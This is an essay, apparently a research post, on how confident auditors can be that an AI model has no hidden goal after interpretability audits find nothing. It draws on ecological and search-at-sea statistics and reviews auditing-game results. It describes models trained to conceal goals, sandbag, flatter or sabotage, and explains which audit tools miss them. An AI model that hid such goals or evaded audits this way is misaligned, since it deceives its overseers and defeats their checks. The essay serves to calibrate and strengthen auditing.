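# How overestimated detection probabilities undermine the conclusion that a model has no hidden goal

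## How does a search that finds nothing become confidence that a hidden goal is absent?

A hidden goal is an objective that an AI model pursues and does not disclose when asked. Developers judge language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly by what the models write. This testing can miss a hidden goal, because a model with an unwanted objective may behave well in every test if good behaviour happens to serve that objective. In an interpretability audit, auditors therefore look for hidden goals in the model's internals, usually while also conversing with it. The internals are the weights, which are the numbers that training fixes, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from those weights each time it processes text.

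Other people can check a hidden goal that auditors find, but when auditors find nothing, someone has to judge how strongly that result suggests the goal is absent. Ecologists who search for invasive animals have the same problem. Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* that showing a population exists requires detecting at least one animal, whereas its absence can only be inferred probabilistically. For AI models, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, lists the difficulty of proving that deception is absent among the basic limits of interpretability, along with the lack of ground truth to compare results with.

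### Planted goals and the tools for finding them

Researchers can practise auditing on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden goal or behaviour. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the AI company's researchers taught a version of its Claude model about 52 fictional errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One of these errors was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It went on to exploit the other five as well, which they took as good evidence that it had a general objective of scoring well with reward models. At first the model's answers readily revealed this objective, so they trained it not to reveal it.

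In an auditing game, auditors try to find what their colleagues have planted in a model organism, without being told what it is. Anthropic gave its model to four such teams. But human auditors are scarce, and they cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench* and tested it on 56 model organisms with 14 planted behaviours among them, such as flattery or secret loyalty to one country's interests. Some of these behaviours are closer to habits than to goals, but the models are trained not to confess them, which makes them useful stand-ins for hidden goals.

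Five interpretability tools recur in this work. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into "features", which behave somewhat like neurons but correspond more cleanly to concepts a person can name. A steering vector is a direction computed from the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers. The auditor adds it to the activations to push the model's behaviour in that direction. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, which gives a rough idea of the words the model is heading towards. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A probe is a simple classifier, trained on activations, that detects whether a particular property is present. In an interview with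 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda described probes as a really boring technique that works.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used such a tool, an activation oracle, on a model trained to play the game Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word without using the word itself. They collected the model's activations on a prompt that did not contain the word, fed them to the oracle and asked about them. The oracle's answers gave both the model's aim and the secret word.

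### The update for clean sweeps

A sweep is one complete application of a search method to the model. A clean sweep is one that reports no hidden goal. Two numbers describe how good the method is. The detection probability, d, is the probability that a sweep reports the hidden goal if the model has one. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that a sweep reports a hidden goal if the model has none.

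Both are conditional probabilities, and the condition is easy to forget. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a manual for people who plan rescues at sea, describes an aircraft looking for an eight-person liferaft in clear daylight, at a stated height, speed and spacing between tracks. The aircraft might have a 75% chance of detecting the raft if it is in the area. That figure is the same whether or not a raft is there, so it doesn't by itself give the chance that there is one. It also applies only to that object under those conditions. The detection probability would be different for a swimmer in fog, and a method's d may likewise differ from one kind of hidden goal to another.

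To get from d to a conclusion about the model, the auditors also need a prior, the probability that the goal is present before they take the sweeps into account. The posterior is the same probability afterwards. Write p for the prior. A clean sweep can come about because the goal is there and the sweep missed it, which has probability (1 − d)p, or because there is no goal and no false alarm, which has probability (1 − f)(1 − p). Bayes' rule takes the share of the first in the total:

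posterior = (1 − d)p / [(1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

*Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Cassady, 2019) derives the same expression for a radar that searches for a target and gets no return above its threshold.

The formula becomes much simpler in odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the posterior for "present" by the posterior for "absent" cancels the long denominator and leaves

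odds after = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

If there are no false alarms (f = 0), a clean sweep multiplies the odds by (1 − d). (If there are some, the multiplier is larger and a clean sweep is weaker evidence that the goal is absent.) The posterior from one sweep becomes the prior for the next, so n clean sweeps multiply the odds by (1 − d)^n if the sweeps are independent and all have the same d.

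Now take a model for which the auditors put the prior at 20%, and suppose they run four sweeps with a claimed detection probability of 0.8 each. All four come back clean. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.2:

| Clean sweeps | Odds that the goal is present | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.20% |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

The auditors started with a one-in-five suspicion and finish at about one in 2,500.

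The 20% prior is only an illustration, but the choice of prior affects the conclusion. In *Invasive species eradication*, Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) imagine two identical islands where managers have put down rat poison, covering one island completely and leaving large gaps on the other. Equal surveys afterwards find no rats on either island. Confidence that the rats are gone should still be higher for the first island, because it was higher before the surveys began. Their worked example happens to use the same prior as the audit, an 80% probability of absence. One survey with a detection probability of 0.6 raises that to just over 90%. This leaves about a 9% chance of surviving rats, compared with the 4.8% chance of a hidden goal that the table gives after one sweep that finds nothing.

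One mistake is to confuse the chance of missing a goal that exists with the chance that a goal exists after a search finds nothing. *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, a study of a pathogen in wild amphibians, draws this distinction explicitly. Four sweeps at d = 0.8 would all miss a real goal 0.16% of the time. The posterior probability that a goal exists is 0.04%, and with a different prior the two figures could be far apart. Another mistake is to leave out the denominator in Bayes' rule. In an example from the U.S. Coast Guard's manual, an area with a 60% chance of containing the object is searched with a detection probability of 75%, and the chance afterwards is given as 15%. That is the probability that the object was there and the searchers missed it. Dividing by the total probability of a failed search gives 0.15/(0.15 + 0.40), or 27%, as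 the probability that the object is there given that the search failed. The manual's method is workable for deciding where to look next, but an audit has to report the probability given a failed search.

The same rule also gives the number of clean sweeps needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. Each clean sweep lowers the log-odds by the same amount, so the number needed is the difference between the starting and target log-odds, divided by that amount. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability* applies this formula to visits to ponds where nobody has seen a given amphibian. For the audited model, lowering the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to 1% takes two clean sweeps.

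### What the 0.04% rests on

The calculation is valid only if the auditors know d, d is the same in every sweep, the sweeps are independent, and there are no false alarms. Independence here means that if the goal is present, one miss does not make the next more likely.

Repeated searches are of doubtful independence when auditors use the same method each time. Ramsey and colleagues mention "device-shy" animals, which other detectors, such as cameras, are more likely to pick up. An animal that avoids a trap on Monday will probably avoid it on Tuesday. Similarly, a goal that leaves no trace in one set of sparse-autoencoder features will leave none when the auditors search those features again.

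This calculation, however, assumes that the auditors know d, the probability of detection. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the simplified method that rescue planners used for some fifty years assumed a 79% detection probability for every search, based on further assumptions about eyesight, aircraft and search patterns. The Coast Guard concedes in its manual that the method's assumptions often did not match what planners faced in practice. The audit's 0.8 is nearly the same number, and it enters the calculation once for every sweep.

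### Why the audited model cannot supply d

A clean sweep gives no sign of how sensitive it was, because it looks the same whether there was no goal or the method missed it.

In the running example, four clean sweeps cannot confirm that d is 0.8. If d is 0.8, the probability of four clean sweeps is 0.8 (no goal) plus 0.2 × 0.0016 (a goal missed four times), or just over 0.80. If the method cannot detect a hidden goal at all, d is zero and four clean sweeps are certain. The result that makes the auditors confident is therefore slightly more probable under a useless method than under a good one, which makes it weak evidence that d is below 0.8.

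Ecologists get around this by using data from elsewhere. Occupancy models, which estimate how often surveys miss a species that is present, need structured records of presence and absence. Ramsey and colleagues note that such records may be impossible to collect late in an eradication programme, when the species is mostly gone. Managers then rely on field experiments, published reports or expert opinion. An auditor with one model and no findings has the same problem from the start. The closest equivalent to a field experiment is an auditing game, in which auditors search for a goal that researchers planted in a model. Measured success in these games varies greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and someone still has to argue that the planted goal resembles a real one.

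### What counts as a clean sweep

In practice, auditors come away from any model with suspicions, so the line between reporting a goal and not reporting one is less clear than assumed so far. The teams in Anthropic's game found many oddities before anyone had the right answer, including that the model put chocolate in sushi and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their model organisms have quirks left over from the base model, so an auditor may find a real problem that nobody planted.

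The U.S. Coast Guard separates detection, or perceiving a sign of something, from recognition, or working out that it is what one is looking for. An audit can fail at either. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a case where recognition failed. The planted behaviour was to write code that hardcodes the answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder showed the auditing agent features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

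Raising the threshold at which auditors report a suspicion lowers both d and f. In one of Cassady's radar examples, a threshold low enough to detect 80% of targets also gives false alarms 35% of the time when there is no target. Raising the threshold, with the same equipment and signal, reduces false alarms to 8% and detections to 50%. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, encountered false alarms while looking for models that deliberately underperform on tests. They tried to draw out hidden ability and watched for a jump in scores, but the scores of some innocent models rose too.

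Activation oracles show the effect even more sharply. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's literal answers were right half the time, no better than chance. Yet ranking cases by the gap between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" placed a sycophantic case above an innocent one 83% of the time. An auditor who relies on the literal answers will therefore get many searches that find nothing, while one who sets a cutoff on the gap will get fewer from the same oracle and activations.

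Oracles also give false answers, and a natural remedy is to accept an answer only if it recurs across samples. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues report that single answers named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. The oracle therefore gave the right word in only about 18% of cases. The stricter rule makes an accepted answer much more reliable, but it also makes the absence of one much weaker evidence that nothing is hidden.

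The auditor therefore has to set the rule for reporting before the first sweep, including which goals count, how strong the evidence must be, and how to treat unresolved leads. Whoever measures d has to use the same rule. But the agent in *AuditBench* always finishes with ten guesses, and it succeeds if any one of them matches the planted behaviour. The grader can pick out the right guess because they know the answer. With a real model nobody knows the answer, so the auditor must decide whether any of the ten guesses is good enough to report. If the auditor reports none and calls the sweep clean, the success rate from *AuditBench* is not the d for that sweep.

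## How far does the conclusion move when the detection probability is set too high?

Suppose the auditors in the running example claim a detection probability of 0.8 per sweep, but the true figure, d, is lower. The audit looks the same, because they still ran four sweeps and all four came back clean. But each clean sweep should have multiplied the odds that the goal is present by (1 − d), and the auditors used 0.2, which is too small. The table gives the probability they should have reached from the same 20% prior.

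| True d | Chance that four sweeps all miss a real goal | Probability that the goal is present | True odds ÷ claimed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16% | 0.04% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 0.64% | 16 |
| 0.4 | 13% | 3.1% | 81 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 9.3% | 256 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 14.1% | 410 |
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 625 |

In every row, the auditors report a 0.04% probability of a hidden goal, or about one in 2,500. If d is really 0.4, the correct probability is about one in 32. If the method cannot detect the goal at all, the probability remains at the prior of one in five.

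The last column is the true chance of a miss divided by the claimed one, raised to the power of the number of sweeps. If the claimed d is 0.8 and the true d is 0.4, the chance that a sweep misses is 0.6 instead of 0.2, which is three times as high, so four sweeps give 3^4 = 81.

"Four clean sweeps" therefore means very little without the detection probability d. Similarly, according to Ramsey and colleagues, a popular rule among managers of eradication programmes is to declare an animal pest gone after two years without a detection, and a weed after three to five, regardless of how likely searchers are to find a survivor.

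### How fast the error grows

The log-odds that the goal is absent, after n clean sweeps from a prior p, are

ln[(1 − p)/p] − n ln(1 − d).

When the auditors raise their estimate of the detection probability d, the log odds they assign to the absence of a hidden goal rise at a rate of n/(1 − d), where n is the number of sweeps. For four sweeps at d = 0.8, the rate is 4/0.2, or 20, so overstating d by 0.01 inflates the odds of absence by about 20%. At d = 0.4, the rate is 6.7, and the same error inflates the odds by about 7%.

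Because n is an exponent, running more sweeps makes the stated figure more sensitive to an error in d. With eight sweeps, claiming 0.8 when the truth is 0.6 understates the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of 256, compared with 16 for four sweeps. The extra sweeps are still useful if they are independent and the method works at all. At a true d of 0.6, eight clean sweeps reduce the probability of a hidden goal to about one in 6,100, but auditors who assumed 0.8 would report one in 1.6 million.

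Because (1 − d) is in the denominator, a better detection method needs a more precise estimate of d. If the auditors claim 0.95 and the truth is 0.90, the chance of a miss is 0.10, twice the 0.05 they assumed, and over four sweeps the error is again sixteenfold. Claiming 0.8 for a true 0.6 produces the same error, but that overestimate is four times as large.

The analysis so far concerns odds. The probability of a goal, by contrast, is more sensitive to d when d is low. Lowering d by 0.01 adds about 0.64 percentage points near d = 0, but less than 0.01 points near d = 0.8. How much an error matters therefore depends on what the auditors want to claim. If the true d is 0.75, the probability is 0.10%, so a claim that it is under 1% still holds, but the figure of 0.04% is too low by a factor of 2.4.

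### An error in the prior does less damage

The prior is more obviously subjective than d, and Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, expect some readers to be uneasy about it. But the calculation uses the prior only once, while it uses d once per sweep. In the running example, raising the prior from 20% to 33% doubles the prior odds and therefore the posterior odds, which moves the answer from 0.04% to 0.08%. Claiming a d of 0.8 when the true value is 0.6 distorts the answer as much as starting from a prior of 20% when the right prior is 80%. If the true d is 0.4, the distortion is as large as if the right prior were 95%.

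In an example from Wintle and colleagues, each survey has a 50% chance of detecting a species that is present, and six surveys find nothing. Raising the prior probability that the species is present from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the posterior from 0.005 to 0.046, almost tenfold. That is a very large change in the prior, and lowering the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.28 while keeping the prior at 0.25 would have about the same effect.

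The choice of prior can also matter little with real eradication data. In *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication*, a study of Argentine ants, the median probability of eradication after surveys that found no ants was 0.957. The researchers tried several priors, and the lowest result was 0.943. Their choice of detection parameters made little difference either, but all the sets they tried gave similar overall sensitivities, so the study did not test what happens when the sensitivity is badly wrong.

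Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, separate the two kinds of error more cleanly. They ask what fraction of planets could have some feature, such as signs of life, if a survey finds it on none of them. They start from five priors, ranging from optimistic to extremely pessimistic. If every observation is certain to be right, surveying about 20 planets brings the best estimate below roughly 5% under all five priors. If 20% of the "no" results are wrong, the best estimate never falls below 20%, no matter how many planets the survey covers. Even a 5% share of wrong "no" results weakens the upper limit more than a 50% chance that any given planet did not belong in the survey, because astronomers can make up for the latter by observing twice as many planets.

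The floor comes from pessimistically assuming that all the doubtful results were misses, and from looking at each planet only once. Auditors search the same model repeatedly, so if their sweeps are independent and d is above zero, the true probability of a hidden goal keeps falling with each sweep that finds nothing. But the rate at which it falls depends on the true d, while the probability the auditors report falls at a rate based on the d they claim. More sweeps will make up for a poor prior, but they won't correct a poor estimate of d.

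### Too high is much worse than too low

With a claimed detection probability d of 0.8, the auditors report a 0.04% probability that the model has a hidden goal. If they have overestimated d, the true probability can be almost 20 percentage points higher. That is about five hundred times the largest error they can make by underestimating d, which is 0.04 points, since even a perfect method would only lower the probability to zero.

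Underestimating d mostly leads to extra work. Wintle and colleagues studied a tree frog in eastern Australia, which ecologists surveyed by searching streams at night or leaving out automatic recorders to pick up its calls. Where the frog was present, a night search detected it 56% of the time, on average, and a recorder 35%. At a site in the best habitat, surveyors needed about nine unsuccessful searches or about 18 silent recordings to be 95% confident that the frog was absent. A surveyor who assumed that searches were only as sensitive as recorders would make about nine unnecessary trips. A surveyor who assumed that recorders were as sensitive as searches would stop after nine silent recordings and report a 5% chance that the frog was present, when the correct figure was roughly 60%.

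This matters more because people seem likelier to set d too high than too low, at least in searches at sea. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) write in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that detection estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' judgement tend to be optimistic. After two years of failed searches, French investigators had asked them to work out where the airliner, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, was most likely to be. In one of those searches, two ships had listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days.

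Stone and colleagues estimated the detection probability for this search cautiously. They capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because such estimates are usually too high, put each beacon's chance of surviving the crash at 0.8, and allowed for the chance that both had failed together. This gave an overall probability of 0.77, so they multiplied the weight of places within 1,730 metres of a ship's path by 0.23. The wreck was within that distance. When investigators later recovered a beacon and connected it to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Probably neither beacon had worked, in which case the true detection probability was close to zero and the multiplier should have been close to one. One failed search had lowered the odds of the correct area, relative to places nobody had searched, by a factor of more than four. Four independent searches credited with the same 0.77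 would have lowered them by a factor of more than 350.

The team doubted that the beacons had worked, so it drew a second map that assumed they had not. The wreck turned out to lie in a high-probability area of that map. Drawing both maps was like calculating the bottom row of the audit's table as well as the row the team believed. I take the case as a warning about careful estimates in particular, because capping the sensors' assumed performance did not help when the object made no sound. A probe that responds to a particular internal signal also cannot detect a goal that never produces that signal.

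The mathematical theory of search mostly assumes that the detection function, which gives the chance of success for a given effort in a given place, is correct. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, supposes that physical laws or repeated testing have already supplied it. Even then, the planners' detection probability for the whole search can be too high. In one of Hong's examples, planners with three units of effort are 90% sure that the target is in the first of two areas. The optimal plan puts 2.6 units in the first area and 0.4 in the second, and the planners expect an 87% chance of detection. If the target is in the second area, the true chance is 33%. An audit team that spends most of a sweep on the goals it considers likely has the same problem if the model has a different goal. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus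 the subjective detection probability*, proves that the true and subjective probabilities both approach one if the search continues indefinitely, but this relies on a sensor that works wherever the target is.

Searchers who check their d by comparing results may also get too high a figure. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) shows how to estimate how many items two searchers both missed, assuming all the items are equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find, both searchers may miss most of them and overestimate the accuracy of their search.

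A measured d can also go out of date. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) models audits that uncover some fraction of a system's hidden failures. If that fraction falls as systems grow, measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment declines towards zero. Auditors who know the fraction can correct for it by dividing the number of failures they found by it. This correction doesn't help when an audit finds no failures, since zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. The auditors then have to account for d through the prior and Bayes' rule, so an outdated d that is too high makes a hidden goal seem less likely than it should.

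### The lowest detection probability that will do

Instead of asking what d is, the auditors can ask how low it could be before their conclusion fails. Write O for the prior odds that the goal is present and T for the highest odds they are prepared to accept. With no false alarms, n clean sweeps are just enough when

O(1 − d)^n = T.

Dividing by O, taking the nth root and rearranging gives the break-even detection probability:

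d* = 1 − (T/O)^(1/n).

For a claim of "under 1%", T is 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, and O is 0.25. The ratio is 0.0404, its fourth root is 0.448, and d* is about 0.55. The auditors assumed that d was 0.8, so they could have overestimated it by almost 0.25 and still been right to say "under 1%". But their actual figure of 0.04% is too low if d is anything below 0.8.

Ramsey and colleagues use the one-sweep version to plan surveys. If managers are already 90% sure that a pest is gone, they need a survey with a 53% chance of detecting any survivors to become 95% sure, and one with a 91% chance to become 99% sure.

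For the audit's 20% prior, the break-even values are:

| Claim about the hidden goal | One clean sweep | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Under 5% | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Under 1% | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Under 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The benefit of extra sweeps in this table depends entirely on the sweeps being independent. If all four miss the same goals, they give no more evidence than one sweep, and reaching "under 1%" requires a detection probability (d) of 0.96.

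Someone also has to choose the target. Wintle and colleagues regard the required confidence as a social and political judgement about how bad a false conclusion of absence would be. The formula then gives the d needed to meet that target. With four sweeps, moving the target from "under 5%" to "under 1%" raises the required d from 0.32 to 0.55, and someone has to produce evidence that the method achieves it.

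### False alarms

The calculations so far assume that the false-alarm rate, f, is zero. When it isn't, the multiplier for each clean sweep is (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is larger than (1 − d). False alarms make clean sweeps less common on models with no hidden goal, so each clean sweep is weaker evidence that a model has none than the simple calculation implies.

With a detection probability d of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.3, each clean sweep multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 0.2/0.7, or 0.286. Four clean sweeps then bring the probability of a goal down to 0.17%, about four times the 0.04% that the auditors get by ignoring f. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent from one sweep to the next. If they instead come from a harmless quirk that sets off every sweep in any innocent model that has it, the correction for f applies only once and the probability is 0.06%.

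The break-even value needs a similar correction and becomes d* = 1 − (1 − f)(T/O)^(1/n). With a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the d required to conclude "under 1%" after four sweeps rises from 0.55 to 0.69.

A low threshold for reporting can give better evidence that a model has no hidden goal, even after the correction for false alarms, so it doesn't follow that auditors should demand very strong evidence before they report anything. If an audit had the same rates as Cassady's radar, four clean sweeps would leave a 0.22% chance of a hidden goal at the low threshold (d = 0.8, f = 0.35) and a 2.1% chance at the high one (d = 0.5, f = 0.08). But auditors would seldom get the better evidence, because an innocent model would pass all four sweeps only 18% of the time at the low threshold, compared with 72% at the high one.

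When d equals f, the multiplier is one and a clean sweep provides no evidence about hidden goals, however large d is. A method that flags 80% of models with hidden goals and 80% of models without them leaves the prior unchanged. *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020) finds the same effect in searches for signs of life, where the conclusions move gradually back towards the prior as the rates of missed and false signals rise. If f is larger than d, a clean sweep makes a hidden goal more likely. With d = 0.2 and f = 0.3, four clean sweeps raise the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to 30%. This could happen if a model trained to conceal its goal also showed auditors fewer oddities than an ordinary model does.

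Auditors therefore need both f and d, but a test on models with planted goals measures only d. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested would also offer its ten guesses about a model with no hidden goal. To use its success rate as evidence that a model has no hidden goal, researchers would have to run the same procedure on models with nothing planted in them and count how often it produced a suspicion that the auditors would have reported.

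## How often do audits find a goal that was planted?

The auditors in the running example claim a detection probability of 0.8. Researchers have run many tests on model organisms, and success rates range from 0 to 1, with most well below 0.8. These rates are only a starting point for estimating d, because a real hidden goal may be harder to find than a planted one.

### Games with human auditors

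Anthropic's 2025 auditing game would be a natural source for a detection probability near 0.8, since three of its four teams found the planted objective, which was to exploit the errors of reward models. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches through the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model through an interface, and it failed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team.

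Four attempts on one model are weak evidence about d. If each team had only a 40% chance of success, at least three of the four would still succeed about 18% of the time. The teams also had different access and used different methods, so 75% is not the success rate of any one method.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) reports a later test in which AI agents audited the same model. A single agent found the objective in about 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%. If the detection probability d were 0.13, four audits that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden goal only from 20% to 12.5%.

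Auditors did worse in the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran. According to Kocher and colleagues, two of the five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They would have got three right by labelling every model as not sandbagging. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, count ten detection methods in that study, including prompting, probes and retraining, none of which reliably identified the underperforming models.

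In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A human researcher had two hours to tell them apart from two innocent models, using the output of Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent. Petri had produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit from about 700 starting instructions. The researcher identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

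That is a perfect score, but the test was small and easy. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and an audit with a d of 0.5 would catch all three one time in eight. Without the human, the audit exposed only one of the three, and a team that read only Petri's summary would have judged the other two clean. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations for those two, but its averaged scores and summary did not reflect them, partly because all five models misbehaved erratically in other ways.

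### AuditBench

With 56 models, *AuditBench* is large enough to show how d varies with the goal and the training, which a handful of models cannot do. Sheshadri and colleagues made the models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, in four ways.

The four ways combine two methods of planting with two methods of preventing confession. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model on either transcripts or documents. Each behaviour has 6,000 transcripts, and in half of them an assistant behaves in the planted way. Each behaviour also has 40,000 documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaved that way. The audited model is told that it is PRISM-4.

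The researchers then had another AI model try to extract confessions, and they rewrote the answers to remove any admission. In the milder method, they fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the stricter method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The models trained with KTO confess least.

The auditing agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can give the audited model standing instructions and converse with it, and in most configurations it also has one other tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then makes its ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 configurations, so each configuration's overall success rate is an average over 896 runs.

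The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a helper model write many passages of raw text, which the audited model continues outside the usual chat format. Two other tools also use a helper model. One has the audited model write the user's messages, and it reached 53.2%. The other chooses the opening words of the audited model's answers, and it reached 51.6%.

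The same three techniques gave no benefit without the helper, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. One reason is that the agent made little use of them. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The detection probability d therefore depends on both the tool and the auditor, so an audit team cannot take d from a demonstration of what the tool can reveal.

If every sweep in the running example had a d of 0.355, four clean sweeps would leave a 4.1% chance of a hidden goal, about a hundred times the 0.04% that the auditors report. A d of 0.58 would leave 0.77%, just enough to support the claim "under 1%", which needs a d of at least 0.55.

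How the audited model was trained mattered as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder method, and in 22.2% on models trained on transcripts with KTO. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model, but its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. On the hardest kind of model, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

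A training error can also affect the models on which researchers measure d. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their KTO models continued past the end of an answer and made up the user's reply. They traced this to the training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, their March 2026 blog post had put the success rate of conversation alone at about 37%. That figure has hardly changed, but some rates for individual tools and behaviours differ more.

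### What the interpretability tools add

Five of the tools use the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. Among models with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but left it at about 34% on transcript-trained ones. Among KTO models, the agent's success rate was lower with these tools than without them, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

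A tool can lower d by sending the auditor after false leads. The clearest case is a steering vector meant to make the model more honest. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the auditing agent spent its time investigating those confessions. The agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confession-seeking prompts did best of the five tools, and each beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

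The table shows how much an interpretability tool can help auditors find one planted behaviour. The model expresses scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The results are for the document-trained model with the milder training against confession. The last column applies each success rate to the running example, assuming that this behaviour is the goal the auditors are worried about and that there are no false alarms.

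| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour | Probability that it is present after four clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 16% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 of 16 | 1.5% |
| Activation oracles | 14 of 16 | 0.006% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 15 of 16 | 0.0004% |

The sparse autoencoders showed the agent features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the tool that chooses the model's opening words also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

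These figures probably overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues developed and tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. Sixteen runs are also too few to measure a high rate precisely. A tool with a true rate of 0.7 would succeed in at least 14 of 16 runs about one time in ten. With a d of 0.7, the chance of a hidden goal after four clean runs would be 0.2%, which is 33 times the figure in the table.

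A model with another behaviour, Contextual Optimism, gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. No interpretability tool helped expose this, and conversation alone rarely exposed it. Having the audited model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model supplying the contexts, worked better. The audited model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then posed as such a user and as someone from a rival laboratory. With the milder training against confession, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

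The interpretability tools may have failed here because several of them read the model's activations on 50 general questions, such as what its goals are. If the behaviour depends on who is asking, those activations may contain little trace of it.

### Rates near zero and near one

The agent's overall success rate of 35.5% is a poor estimate of its chance of finding any given behaviour, because it finds some almost every time and others almost never. Conversation alone reliably exposes flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these show up in ordinary answers, but it seldom exposes a behaviour that appears only with a particular kind of user or topic.

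Changing the tool changes which behaviours the agent finds. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of 50 conversations that Petri had held with each model. They report these results over the four versions of each model:

| Planted behaviour | Conversation alone | With Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information that might help users harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
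| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Petri's summaries more than double the probability of detecting a model that defers to its users, although the bottom row alone makes them look slightly harmful. They did worse on animal welfare because the agent relied on them too heavily. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and half of those runs tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

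Averages like these can badly mislead an auditor who has a clean result. With conversation alone, the agent finds the animal-welfare behaviour in 15 runs out of 16, but in one kind of model it finds the opposition to AI regulation in only 1 run out of 16. Using the average rate of 0.5, four runs that found nothing would lower a 20% prior probability of a hidden goal to 1.5%. The correct figure is 0.0004% if the only candidate is the animal-welfare behaviour, and 16% if it is the opposition to regulation.

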